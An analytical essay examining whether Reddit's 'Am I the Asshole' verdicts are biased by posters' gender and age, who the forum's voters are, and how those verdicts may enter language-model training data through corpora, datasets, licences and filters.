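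It is also unclear whether the men did more or only wrote about themselves in more active language. "I ended up missing her party" and "I skipped her party" can describe the same evening. Betti and colleagues cite research in which women more often framed their experiences as events that happened to them, and suggest that "agentic language" may account for part of the gap. If so, voters are responding partly to how people tell their stories, and the gap does not necessarily mean that men behave worse. Betti and colleagues recommend measuring agency across the whole forum, which would help but would not show what happened.

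### Too few similar pairs to rule out bias

The title of the study, *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender*, overstates the evidence. The interval for the similar pairs runs from 10 points in men's favour to 16 points against them. The gap in the full data is 14 points, so these pairs alone are compatible both with no voter bias and with voter bias causing the whole gap. To narrow the margin of error from 13 points to 3, Betti and colleagues would have needed about 1,200 pairs that raters considered similar, but they had only 699 pairs in total, similar or not.

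Stricter matching doesn't resolve the question either. When Betti and colleagues lowered the maximum distance below 0.25, the gap was smaller and not significant, and they take this as a sign that closer matches remove it. But lowering the maximum also removes pairs, and below 0.20 fewer than 120 were left. With 120 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points in each direction, so a real effect of 6 points would usually not be significant.

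The argument also assumes that a smaller distance means a better match. Betti and colleagues checked this against the ratings and found no significant relationship between the distance within a pair and how similar raters thought the two stories were (Kendall's tau −0.10, p = 0.17). The check covered only pairs with a distance of up to 0.25, so the measure may still distinguish these from pairs of very different stories. Within that range, however, the result gives little reason to trust the closest pairs more than the rest.

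The 30-point gap in the other rated pairs is puzzling too. If poor matching only restored the forum's usual association between gender and verdict, these pairs should show a gap of about 14 points, as randomly chosen men and women would. The interval begins at 14, so chance may have inflated the figure. Alternatively, raters may have tended to call two stories dissimilar when one person had plainly behaved worse, in which case sorting the pairs by similarity would partly sort them by verdict.

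Betti and colleagues treat the overall gap of six points as a by-product of bad matches, but they also report that most of it comes from the one exception, friendship and relationships. If bad matches explain the whole gap, the exception is probably an error too. But they present the exception as a finding in their abstract, which fits better with the exception being real and bad matches explaining only part of the gap. A larger set of ratings within this topic could show which explanation is right.

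The full set of 699 pairs gives the most useful upper limit on the direct effect. If bad matches mainly inflate the gap, as the ratings suggest, the effect in stories of this kind is probably at most about six points, and quite possibly zero. That is well below the 14-point gap, so the view that voter bias explains the whole gap looks wrong for these stories. Six points would still matter to the people concerned, because it would raise a poster's chance of being found at fault from 15% to 21%.

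This limit also cannot be extended to the rest of the forum. The 699 men are 6% of the men in the data, and the other 11,110 had no sufficiently similar woman. Betti and colleagues warn that their estimate applies only to stories that both men and women tell, not to AITA as a whole. Voters might react most strongly to gender in the situations that matching leaves out, such as a new father who does not want to take parental leave or a mother who leaves her children with their father. The odds ratio may therefore have dropped from 2.21 to 1.52 because matching removed differences between the stories, or because it removed the stories in which voters are most biased.

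Posts without a marker are also missing. According to *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$s!!* (2021), a study of Reddit's advice forums, readers may guess the gender of such posters from context, for instance by assuming someone with a girlfriend is a man. Betti and colleagues accept that their estimate could be inaccurate if voters judge these posts differently.

### The other person's gender

Most couples on AITA are a man and a woman, so matching a husband's story with a wife's changes both the gender of the poster and the gender of the other person in the story.

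Suppose voters don't care about the poster's gender but are six points more likely to blame anyone in conflict with a woman. Husbands would then be blamed six points more often than wives, and a study of matched couples would record this as an effect of the poster's gender. More generally, if voters add *a* points of blame for a male poster and *b* points when the other party is a woman, a comparison of couples measures *a + b* and cannot separate the two.

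This problem is smaller in stories about family, because both sons and daughters quarrel with their mothers. In the pair about lending money, the counter-party was a mother both times. Comparing such stories comes closer to measuring *a* alone. Betti and colleagues found almost no gap for family and a positive one for friendship and relationships, roughly as would happen if *a* were near zero and *b* were not. On this reading, the exception would show that voters protect women from other people's bad behaviour, not that they hold men to a stricter standard. This is only one possible reading, and nobody has tested it on the forum's voters.

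Three findings are reasons to take this view seriously. *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$s!!* found that men's posts on AITA contain twice as many feminine words as masculine ones, so men write mostly about women. *Gender biases in attributions of blame for workplace mistreatment* used videos in which a person mistreated a colleague, and varied the gender of each. How much viewers blamed the colleague depended on the combination of genders and on the kind of mistreatment, although the effects were small. Sharma and colleagues varied the narrator's and the counter-party's gender separately in AITA stories and asked language models for verdicts. The counter-party's gender had the larger effect.

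Pairs of stories in which the other person has the same gender would help. The preprint contains one such pair, in which a 16-year-old boy and a 19-year-old woman each complain that a girlfriend went out instead of spending time with them. But one couple is different-sex and the other is same-sex, and voters may react to that as well. Stories about friends, siblings and colleagues avoid this problem, so they are better for testing the effect of the poster's gender. Betti and colleagues grouped friends and partners in one topic and do not report results for friends alone.

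### Different voters for different posts

The assumption that every post faces the same jury is doubtful. People choose which posts to open, and men may be drawn to different titles from women. Hou and colleagues found that commenters favour posters of their own gender. If more men than usual vote on men's posts, their leniency could offset harsher verdicts from women. The matched pairs would then show little difference even though individual voters were biased.

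An average close to zero can also hide opposing biases. PsyPost's *Neurolinguistic priming reveals contrasting gender biases in Republicans and Democrats* reports an experiment in which Republicans were harder on girls and women who defied authority, while Democrats were harder on boys and men who did so. Neither group showed a significant gender bias about cheating or dishonesty. The verdict on a post about disobeying a parent could therefore depend on who read it, while a post about a broken promise might get the same verdict from everyone.

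### Age

Betti and colleagues controlled for age but did not test its effect. They required the two posters in a pair to be within five years of each other so that age would not distort the comparison of men and women. Their causal graph includes a direct arrow from age to the verdict, but they give no estimate for it. Their breakdown by age group shows only that men fare worse than women at every age.

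The same method could pair older posters with younger ones of the same gender. It might work less well, because age changes what people quarrel about. A 45-year-old and a 20-year-old may both argue about money with a parent, but the older one could be paying for the parent's care and the younger one asking for help with rent. There would also be few posts by older people to match, because half of the posters are between 19 and 26. Nobody yet knows whether older posters fare slightly worse because of their age or because of their stories.

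### Experiments on people

No one seems to have published a reply to Betti and colleagues, or an experiment in which people judge the same forum story with the genders changed. Related experiments have had mixed results. Some that used invented stories found results that favoured women. Betti and colleagues contrast these with work on the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In that work, changing the protagonist's gender did not affect how much people blamed them.

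Shurchkov, an economist at Wellesley College, ran an experiment closer to the situation on a forum, in which participants saw identical social media posts under men's and women's names and could flag them as concerning. They flagged women's posts less often on average. But men became more likely to flag a woman's post as its topic became more stereotypically male, while women showed no such pattern. Flags on Twitter's own fact-checking programme were consistent with these results. The experiment shows that people online can treat the same words differently depending on who appears to have written them, although flagging a post as misinformation is not the same as blaming someone for a quarrel. It also suggests that the effect varies with the topic, so an average over a whole forum could miss it.

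The materials for a direct test already exist. Sharma and colleagues rewrote 11,270 AITA stories in four versions each, one for every combination of the poster's and the counter-party's gender. They paid crowd workers to check that a sample of the rewrites read naturally, but did not ask them who was at fault. Asking people that question, with each person seeing only one version of a story, would separate the effects of the two genders, which matching cannot do in stories about couples. If participants blamed the poster about a fifth of the time, roughly 3,000 verdicts for men and 3,000 for women would be enough to detect a difference of three percentage points. Recruiting AITA users would make the results more relevant to the forum, since crowd workers may be older and less used to judging strangers.

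## Whose moral views the verdicts record

Even if such an experiment found that voters ignore a poster's gender and age, AITA's verdicts would still be the opinions of a particular crowd, and another crowd might have decided many of the cases differently. On this view, the main skew comes from who judges. Betti and colleagues call the forum's judgments invaluable for understanding social norms, meaning a group's shared beliefs about appropriate behaviour. This group is young, mostly white and mostly American, and probably has more women than men. Its members could apply the same standard to everyone and still hold a standard that most people their parents' age would reject.

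### Who uses the forum

The fullest description of AITA's users comes from Vice's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’*, which reports a survey that a journalist ran with the forum's moderators in August 2019. Of the more than 15,000 people who completed it, 77% were aged 18 to 34, just over 10% were younger, and only 3.4% were 45 or older. Over 80% were white, 68% lived in North America and 22% in Europe. The forum's users judge marriages, among other things, but just under 70% of respondents had never married.

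Three quarters of respondents placed themselves left of centre. On a standard psychological questionnaire about moral values, they gave the most weight to fairness and the avoidance of harm and the least to purity, which covers matters such as chastity. Conservatives tend to care more about loyalty and authority as well. AITA users would therefore probably judge a poster who had defied a father's wishes less harshly than a more traditional community would.

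The forum seems to differ from the rest of Reddit mainly in gender. Reddit as a whole is young too, with 44% of users aged 18 to 29, according to a figure cited in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025). But De Candia cites a figure of 63.2% for the share of Reddit users who are men, whereas 63% of the AITA survey's respondents were women. Vice warns that women are more likely to complete surveys, and Beaulac, the forum's founder, suspected that the angry teenage boys he often had to deal with had not taken part. Some respondents also gave joke answers.

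Hou and colleagues found 105,376 users who had stated their gender and age consistently in their own posts, and 69% of them were women. This figure may be too high, because women may be more willing to post or to state their gender. A female majority is likely because both methods found one, but its size is uncertain.

The survey is also old. AITA had 1.2 million subscribers at the time and has grown about twentyfold since, but no one seems to have published a later survey of its gender mix. The respondents were volunteers who made up about 1.5% of the forum's users.

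### From a hidden electorate to a single label

Even an accurate survey of subscribers would not show who decides a given case. Just over half of the respondents had never posted or commented, and only 3.6% commented frequently. Most users give their verdict by upvoting someone else's comment, and those votes are anonymous, so researchers could not tell whether a verdict on a mother-in-law came mainly from daughters-in-law.

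Commenters are easier to study, but the age and gender of most of them are also unknown. In Hou and colleagues' data, about 1.9 million people had commented on AITA, and 89% of them had never written a post there, where they might have given their age and gender with a tag like "(26F)". The final analysis covers 18,111 commenters, less than 1% of the total.

Voters and commenters seem to mostly agree. Yudkin and colleagues calculated the share of fault-finding comments on each post twice, once counting every comment equally and once weighting comments by their upvotes. The two measures had a correlation of 0.96. Some of this agreement is built in because both measures use the same comments, but the correlation would be lower if voters often preferred verdicts that few commenters gave. However, survey respondents who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to say that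 they enjoyed passing judgment in public. This suggests that the people who write the verdicts may be slightly more traditional than those who only read them, although the analysis didn't control for anything else.

A small group of regulars also writes many of the verdicts. According to *amitheasshole flairs*, 582 people had each written the winning comment at least fifty times by April 2023, for a total of at least 29,100 verdicts. Other users' votes decided which comments won.

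The flair then reduces the vote to one tag, which can turn a modest difference between two crowds into opposite verdicts. In an invented case, a father charges his adult daughter rent, and 55% of voters under 35 would blame him, but only 30% of older voters would. If everyone upvotes the leading comment on their own side, a crowd with the age mix of the 2019 survey (about 87% under 35) blames him by 52% to 48%, and the flair is YTA. A crowd with equal numbers of younger and older voters clears him by 57% to 43%. The two crowds differ by only nine points, and the flair doesn't show that the forum was almost evenly split. The mix of voters matters much less in the many cases where nearly everyone agrees.

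### Whether a judge's background changes the verdict

This matters only if people of different backgrounds reach different verdicts. The best evidence that they do is the preference for one's own gender that Hou and colleagues measured. Their statistical model gives each post and each commenter a separate baseline, so it largely compares people who judged the same story.

The preference appears only when the poster and the other person in the dispute are of different genders. When both are women or both are men, whether a commenter shares their gender makes no measurable difference (−0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 0.9). Commenters therefore seem to take sides between a man and a woman rather than favour their own gender in general.

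The disadvantage to men of a mostly female crowd, roughly two points on average, should therefore fall entirely on disputes between a man and a woman. The preference in those disputes is 5.4 points, which would leave men about 3.4 points worse off. The estimate assumes that voters resemble the commenters in the sample. Betti and colleagues found a gap in stories about friendship and relationships but almost none in stories about family. This matches the pattern only somewhat, because family disputes can also be between a man and a woman, such as a brother and sister.

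The sample also shows little sign that men seek out men's stories, which would give men's and women's posts different judges. Men wrote 20% of the comments on men's posts and 18% of those on women's.

Age has a similar but weaker effect. The preference for posters of a similar age is clear among commenters aged 20 and no longer statistically significant at 38. It is larger when the poster and the counter-party are far apart in age. In that case, each 1.5-fold reduction in the age ratio between commenter and poster is associated with a 1.5-point higher chance that the commenter clears the poster. At that rate, a 25-year-old commenter would be about 2.6 points less likely to clear a 50-year-old than another 25-year-old. Most AITA users are at the ages where the preference is strongest, so older posters could fare slightly worse there even if people of every age were equally likely to side with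 their peers.

De Candia tried to predict commenters' verdicts from their other activity on Reddit. She took commenters who had written more than 15 comments on AITA and recorded which of 1,000 other forums each had posted in. She also included the age and gender of the poster being judged, but not of the commenter. She then trained a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, on three quarters of about 185,000 comments and tested it on the rest. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on favourable and unfavourable comments) was 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. De Candia concludes that a person's history on the site is a good predictor of their judgments, as cultural background would be offline.

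The result is weaker than it looks, because she appears to have split the data by comment and not by commenter, so the same person could be in both the training and the test set. A list of forums can identify someone almost as well as a name, and a random forest with deep trees could memorise which individuals tend to be harsh. Her other results fit this suspicion. With only 10 or 12 selected features, balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.59, and logistic regression, a simpler method that cannot memorise people so easily, scored 0.52. The logistic model's settings may partly explain its low score, since it caught only 7% of the unfavourable comments. If the forest did memorise people, its success would still show that some commenters are consistently harsher than others, but not that their interests or culture made them so. Keeping each person's comments together in either the training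 or the test set would show whether the forest's success depended on memorising people.

Xi and Singh's *Morality in The Mundane* (2024) also uses the other forums people visit to infer their interests, but it studies the reasons they give for their verdicts. It covers 104,915 popular comments by 46,519 people who had each written a winning comment before. Xi and Singh assigned each person to one of eighteen fields, such as sport or science, and tested whether the kinds of words people used differed by field. People interested in art used the most words of worry, concern and confidence, while those interested in gaming or science used more words of obligation, such as "should" and "must".

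The study did not test whether commenters' interests changed their verdicts. A gamer and a painter might both write NTA, with one arguing that the poster had no obligation to lend the money and the other worrying about how the poster felt. The study therefore supports the view that a commenter's background affects what they write under a post, but does not show whether it affects whom they blame.

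### How far other people would agree

The main counterargument is that AITA's users may judge conflicts much as other people do, whatever their age and politics. The best evidence for this comes from Yudkin and colleagues, who analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from 2018 to 2021. They sorted the conflicts into 29 types, such as broken promises, rudeness and "relational omission" (failing to do what someone close to you wants or expects), then made three comparisons with people outside the forum.

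| What they compared | On AITA | Outside AITA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common each type of conflict is | 369,161 posts | 510 stories from a representative US sample | 0.73 |
| How harshly people judge each type | Voters, on AITA posts | 144 other participants, on the 510 stories | 0.68 |
| How harshly people judge each post | Voters, on 5,090 posts | 1,227 online workers, on the same posts | 0.59 |

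Each of the 510 participants in the representative sample described a time when they had worried that they were "in the wrong", but they did not judge any stories. The first correlation shows that ordinary Americans have roughly the same conflicts that people bring to AITA, though the most common type differed. On AITA it was doing something that a person close to you disapproves of, while in the representative sample it was harming or offending someone by accident.

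Two groups can agree about which conflicts occur and still disagree about who was at fault. The second correlation comes closer to showing agreement about fault, because the types of conflict that AITA condemns most are generally those that other people condemn most. But the two groups judged different stories, and the correlation compares 29 averages. The average for broken promises, for example, combines posts by men and women of all ages, so a moderate bias against men could leave the ranking of the types almost unchanged.

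Both groups judged the same posts only in the third comparison. A correlation of 0.59 means that AITA's judgments account for about 35% of the variation in the workers' judgments. True agreement is probably higher, because only three or four workers read each post, which makes their average verdicts noisy. If two workers' verdicts on the same post typically had a correlation of 0.3, the average verdicts of a very large group of workers would have had a correlation of about 0.76 with the forum's. But Yudkin and colleagues chose equal numbers of posts that AITA had cleared, condemned and disagreed about. Condemned posts are much rarer on the forum itself, and including so many of them makes a high correlation easier to reach.

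A correlation also ignores any difference in overall severity. If the workers had blamed every poster ten points more often than AITA did, the correlation would still be 0.59. The workers were not representative of the country either, since their average age was 34 and 58% were women. Yudkin and colleagues nevertheless take the result as support for the idea that AITA's evaluations hold for the broader population. Nautilus went further and reported that the follow-up survey had confirmed that the findings apply to the general population. The evidence supports the narrower claim that AITA's verdicts are recognisable to other Americans and agree with theirs more often than they would by chance.

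A different crowd might disagree with AITA's voters about relational omissions. The voters were most lenient about these, with 24% of the weighted verdicts unfavourable, compared with 45% for cheating. Yudkin and colleagues find this reassuring for people who worry about setting boundaries, but note that societies that stress family duty may judge such dilemmas differently. Omissions were more common in conflicts with mothers than with boyfriends, so a young, unmarried crowd is often deciding what grown children owe their parents. People usually judge failures to act more mildly than harmful acts, which may explain much of the leniency. Asking a crowd of parents to judge the same conflicts would be a good way to test whether the rest depends on who is voting.

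Yudkin and colleagues list the effect of gender among the questions their data could answer but they did not address. A first step could be to compare the workers' verdicts on the 5,090 posts with the forum's. If both showed the same gap between male and female posters, the forum's unusual membership would be an unlikely cause of the gap.

### Paid judges of forum stories

Some researchers take conflicts from AITA but have other people judge them. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) took 30,000 AITA titles, ignored the votes, and paid crowd workers to write and rate rules of conduct that the titles brought to mind. A model trained on the result learns from the workers' judgments instead of the forum voters'.

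The group had only 137 workers, of whom 55% were women, 89% were white, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. They were older than AITA's users, and the largest age group was people in their thirties (39%), but 63% had no children. Replacing the voters therefore made the judges older but not much more diverse in race or nationality.

Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers rate each of 400 rules to see whether the workers' backgrounds affected their ratings. Women expected more people to agree with a judgment than men did, but only by about a fifth of a step on a five-step scale. Workers in cities and in states that vote Democratic also expected slightly more agreement. These ratings measure what a worker thinks other people believe, not whom the worker would blame.

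The results for how good or bad an action is are harder to interpret. According to the text, women, younger people and the highly educated rated actions more favourably, but the accompanying table shows a significant effect only for education. Either way, the instructions left little room for personal views, because workers had to record the judgment in the rule, not their own. A man and a woman who disagreed about the rule "It is rude to skip a sister's wedding" should both have marked it as describing bad behaviour.

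The workers who wrote the rules had more freedom, and the test did not cover them. They chose which rule to write for each title, and one title can suggest rules that favour opposite sides. For "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend", one worker might write that people should look after their partners, and another that it is fine to avoid catching an illness. The titles also leave out most of the story and usually the poster's age and gender, although workers might guess them from a word such as "girlfriend".

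## How forum verdicts get into training data

AITA's verdicts can shape a language model only if its developers train it on them. Leading laboratories do not publish what share of their training text comes from AITA, or from Reddit as a whole. The evidence comes from open corpora (collections of training text that anyone can download), older models whose developers described their data, court cases, and research datasets. It shows several routes from the forum to a model, but not how many verdicts reached any particular commercial model.

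*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an open corpus of the same name, reviewed what developers had disclosed about the training data of the main models of 2023. OpenAI had said that GPT-4's data came from the internet and third-party providers. Google listed web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversations for PaLM 2 but gave no amounts. Meta said little about the sources for Llama 2 except that it had avoided its own users' data. Soldaini and colleagues knew "next to nothing" about the data for Anthropic's Claude.

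### Archived copies of Reddit

The best-documented route is Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts and comments that researchers have downloaded in bulk. Meta used it in 2022 for OPT, a model trained on 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Soldaini and colleagues used it for Dolma, a corpus that includes about 377 million Reddit posts and comments written between December 2005 and March 2023. Their paper lists two sizes for this material, 89 billion tokens in the summary table and 80 billion in the main text. Using the higher figure, Reddit makes up 2.9% of the corpus.

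They give no figure for AITA, but its share of Dolma can be roughly estimated from other data. Yudkin and colleagues analysed 369,161 posts from 2018 to 2021. Stories in another AITA dataset average about 410 tokens, so these posts would come to about 150 million. Dolma leaves out short comments, but if a fifth of the 11 million comments on those posts were long enough, and were as long as the average Reddit document in Dolma, they would add about 520 million tokens. AITA's output from those four years would then be about 0.75% of Dolma's Reddit text and 0.02% of the whole three-trillion-token corpus, which is as much text as about 5,000 novels. The fifth is a guess, and the forum was also active before and after those years.

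### Verdicts separated from their stories

A Reddit thread is a tree, with the story at the root and comments that branch into replies. A training corpus consists of plain documents, so developers have to decide how to flatten the tree. Soldaini and colleagues tried three ways:

- Every story and every comment becomes a document of its own.
- The comments in a thread become one dialogue, and the story stays separate.
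- The story and all its comments become one document.

The researchers trained small models on each version and compared their scores on general tests, such as science questions and common-sense reasoning. Separate documents gave the best results, perhaps because joining the pieces required artificial formatting that interfered with learning. None of the tests measured moral judgment, so the researchers had no reason to consider how the choice would affect text from a forum like AITA.

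Dolma separates the verdicts from the stories. In the thread about the secret marriage, the woman's story would be in one document and the comment that blamed her in another, with nothing to connect them. The comment would still convey part of the story, because it mentions a husband and what he expected. But an age and gender marker such as "(26F)" would usually be in a different document from the tag "YTA".

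Posters sometimes add the verdict to the story itself, for example by writing "Edit: I accept that I was wrong." Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) note that users edit their posts in response to comments. They wanted models to predict the verdict without such hints, so for *Scruples*, their dataset of AITA stories, they recovered each original text from a bot that reposts it as a comment. Dolma's documentation does not mention a step like this.

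Meta's developers flattened the threads differently for OPT and kept only the longest chain of comments in each, which reduced the Reddit data by 66%. On AITA, a chain starts with a reply to the story, and that reply usually contains a verdict. The longest chain probably contains the longest argument, and the reply that started it may not have the most votes. Training data prepared this way may therefore contain more disputed verdicts than a visitor sees in the flair and top comment.

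### Web pages that contain or retell the threads

Most training text comes from general web crawls. Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion pages collected since 2007, supplied 81% of Dolma's tokens. When a crawler saves an AITA thread as a web page, the story and the leading comments stay in one document. A few thousand crawled threads could therefore teach a model more about verdicts than many more comments separated from their stories. Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, drew 67% of its training mix from Common Crawl and 15% from C4, a cleaned-up extract of the same archive. Its listed sources include no Reddit archive, so any AITA threads it learned from probably came from web pages.

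Reddit has made this route harder to use. In 2024 it began to limit how fast unknown crawlers could load its pages, and in August 2025 it restricted the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, according to Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies for allegedly using its content*. Corpora collected since then may contain fewer threads taken directly from the site, but older crawls are still in circulation.

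Other sites also retell AITA stories. WHYY's article about the forum includes Carson's complaint about the phone case and the outraged replies, and Nguyen and colleagues reprint the marriage thread in a research paper. Dolma contains 70 billion tokens of academic papers, so the forum's verdicts can also enter a corpus through research about it. They could also enter through videos of people reading threads aloud, if developers train on the transcripts. Editors and video makers presumably choose entertaining cases, so these copies are unlikely to be typical of the forum.

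OpenAI built WebText in 2019 to train GPT-2. It collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but not the Reddit posts themselves, and used votes on Reddit to decide which pages to include. AITA posts are stories rather than links, so the forum can have contributed very little to WebText.

### Licences and lawsuits

Reddit also sells access to its content. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary of a court ruling, describes licensing agreements that cover the use of Reddit's content in AI tools from Google and OpenAI. This is good evidence that both companies have lawful access to the forum's text, but it does not show that they train on AITA, since a tool can also look up a thread and quote it without training on it. A licensed feed could keep each thread intact, with every verdict attached to its story and its score, and so would be more informative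 than Dolma's separate documents.

Reddit has sued companies, including Anthropic, that it accuses of taking its content without a licence. It alleges that Anthropic used automated software to copy Reddit content and trained Claude on it. Reddit makes five claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (interference with Reddit's servers), interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright. A federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to a state court in San Francisco.

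The judge's order decides only which court will hear the case. Some of its statements sound like findings against Anthropic, for example that Reddit's user agreement binds the company, but Rijo points out that they rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. If the case goes further, evidence about which forums the software visited could become public, which would be more useful here than the ruling on jurisdiction.

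The second case is against Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and SerpApi, which sells a tool for collecting Google's search results. Reddit alleges that they bypassed Google's protections against bots to obtain extracts from Reddit posts. On 31 July 2026 (MLex, *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI*, 2026), a federal judge let most of the claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act go ahead. The judge dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, ruling that federal copyright law displaces them, although the judge in the Anthropic case had held that similar claims could stand.

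This second case concerns a way that forum verdicts could reach a model's answers without training. According to Loeb & Loeb, Reddit alleges that Perplexity puts the extracts into a database that its system draws on to answer questions. A user who asks whether they were wrong to skip a wedding could therefore get an answer based on an AITA thread that was not in the model's training data. A test of such a product would measure the combined effect of the retrieved threads and the model's own tendencies.

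### Datasets built to teach or test moral judgment

Researchers have also deliberately collected AITA verdicts into datasets for teaching models moral judgment. *Scruples* contains 32,766 stories from November 2018 to April 2019 and 626,714 judgments from the comments. Lourie and colleagues took the stories from Pushshift and counted judgments only from direct replies to them. Half of the stories have eight judgments or fewer. Each story comes with a count for every tag, so a model can learn whether a case divided the forum as well as which side won.

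The forum looks harsher in these counts of individual judgments than in its flairs. In one of the dataset's test portions, 29.8% of judgments blame the poster and 4.8% blame everyone. Excluding INFO tags, 35% of judgments go against the poster, compared with only about 20% of flairs in the moderators' later figures. The different years may explain some of the gap, but most stories also have some critics whom the majority outvotes. A model trained on individual judgments would therefore learn to blame posters more often than one trained on flairs.

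The software that read the tags also made some mistakes. In a sample that Lourie and colleagues checked by hand, about 9% of the comments it counted as blaming the poster did not, compared with about 1% of those it counted as blaming the other person. It also missed some comments of each kind. Together, these errors would make the poster look slightly more at fault than the commenters intended, but not enough to explain the difference from the flairs.

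A second part of *Scruples* reduces the stories to short phrases, such as "putting parsley on my roommates scrambled eggs". Paid workers chose the less ethical action in each of 10,000 pairs of these phrases. The phrases usually omit the poster's age and gender, so any preference the forum's voters had for women or young people would mostly disappear at this step.

*Social Chemistry 101*, by Forbes and colleagues, uses AITA titles from Lourie and colleagues, who had already dropped the opening "AITA for" and put the titles into the present tense. It also includes about 32,000 situations from r/confessions, where people tell personal stories. The Allen Institute for AI, where much of this work took place, then combined *Social Chemistry 101*, *Scruples* and other datasets to train Delphi, a 2021 model that answers moral questions. The *Social Chemistry 101* examples trained Delphi on the judgments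 of paid workers rather than the forum's votes.

Several later datasets are meant for testing models, not training them. Sharma and colleagues' rewritten stories are one example, and *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares models' judgments with the full spread of the forum's. Because the original stories were public, a model may have been trained on some of them, perhaps with their verdicts. If it memorized the original verdict, it might give the same answer when the genders are changed and so look less biased than it is. Software such as Soldaini and colleagues' toolkit can search a corpus for test stories, but only if the corpus is available.

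### Upvotes as a training signal

Post-training often relies on a preference model, which scores replies so that developers can train an assistant to give the ones that score highest. Reddit is an obvious source of training data for this model because its users vote on replies. Researchers at Anthropic used Reddit votes this way in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They used the Reddit archive Pushshift to find pairs of comment sequences that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. This produced 1.1 million training pairs, about 13% of a mixture that also included Stack Exchange answers and corrections of vandalism on Wikipedia.

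They left AITA out because it overlapped with Commonsense Morality, a dataset on which they planned to fine-tune the model later, not because of the quality or fairness of its verdicts. AITA material could therefore still enter their experiments through that dataset.

The researchers used about fifty forums, including r/relationship_advice, one of the two advice forums where Botzer and colleagues found harsher judgments of men. In this data, the comments stay attached to the poster's story, and the preference model learns which reply voters preferred. If voters on that forum prefer criticism when the poster is a man, the pairs of replies would record this preference more directly than pretraining text does. The researchers also trained the model to predict the text of the winning sequence, because this improved results on later tasks. The model was therefore trained to write popular replies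 as well as rank them.

These were research models, and the choice of forums in 2021 is weak evidence about the assistants Anthropic sells in 2026. Other researchers have continued to use Reddit as a source of preferences. *ComPO* (2024) adapts models to particular communities and reports results for forums about finance, history, science, politics, and gender and sexuality. Its method could teach a model to answer as AITA commenters would, but these results do not show that anyone has done this with a commercial assistant.

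### What the filters remove

Developers discard most of the text they collect, and several common filters are likely to affect AITA in particular. For example, Raffel and colleagues, who introduced C4 in 2020, removed pages that contained any word on a blocklist of profane terms. The list very probably includes "asshole", in which case the filter would remove pages that spell out the forum's name. The abbreviations "AITA" and "YTA" would not trigger it, nor would a news article that prints "a**hole". C4 may therefore contain fewer original AITA threads than polite retellings of their stories.

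Dolma's makers chose different filters for Reddit. The right-hand column of the table is inference from the rules.

| Rule in Dolma | Likely effect on AITA |
|---|---|
| Drop comments under 500 characters and stories under 400 | Bare verdicts disappear, and comments that give reasons remain |
| Drop comments with a score below 3 | Unpopular verdicts disappear |
| Drop posts marked "over 18" and everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums | Some stories about sex disappear |
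| Drop text that a classifier rates as hateful or sexual | Some comments with insults disappear |
| Drop exact copies | Reposted stories remain if anyone changed a word |

Five hundred characters is about 90 words, so the first rule alone removes a large part of what voters see. If commenters write more when they blame a poster than when they reassure one, the remaining comments will be harsher than the forum as a whole. The toxicity classifier might have the opposite effect by removing angry comments about posters, but it could just as well remove comments that clear a poster, since those are often angry at the other person. Dolma is open, so anyone could settle the question by counting the tags before and after each filter.

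The rule on "over 18" posts could also remove some of the threads in which voters are most likely to treat men and women differently. Betti and colleagues found their main exception, a gap against men, in stories about friendship and relationships. Some of the relationship stories must concern sex, and those are the most likely to carry the "over 18" marker.

Soldaini and colleagues tried two settings of the toxicity classifier on web pages. The permissive one removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and the strict one removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Models trained on the strictly filtered text did better on the tests, but the researchers chose the permissive setting because they needed three trillion tokens. They planned to collect more pages and filter more strictly in later versions. Stricter filtering would probably remove a larger share of comments from AITA than from a gardening forum.

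Filtering rules for web pages can separate a verdict from its reasons. Dolma's web filters delete paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, such as a flair or an "NTA" on its own line. They also delete any paragraph that exactly repeats an earlier one. If a commenter writes "NTA." on the first line and explains the verdict below, the first line passes the punctuation rule. But the repeat rule deletes it, because thousands of other pages contain the same paragraph, and keeps the explanation. A reader could usually still infer the verdict from the explanation, and a model may be able to as well.

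Filters can also favour some writers over others. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that "quality" filters use "inherently ideological" criteria and that existing tools for detecting toxic language discriminate against minorities, though this evidence is not about gender or age. Meta's filters for LLaMA favoured pages resembling Wikipedia or the sources it cites. Regardless of who wrote it, a first-person account of a quarrel with a mother-in-law resembles neither.

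The vote threshold is the most plausible way for gender to matter. Hou and colleagues found that commenters tend to side with their own gender. If voters do the same and are mostly women, comments that take a man's side against a woman would fall below the threshold slightly more often than comments that take the woman's side. The effect is likely to be small, because the preference is only a few percentage points and most comments with any support reach a score of 3.

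### Posts and comments that models wrote

We have assumed for all of these routes that people wrote the verdicts. That is safe for Dolma, whose Reddit text ends in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but not for newer collections. The people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues often had a model write messages for them, and a poster can just as easily have one write or polish an AITA story.

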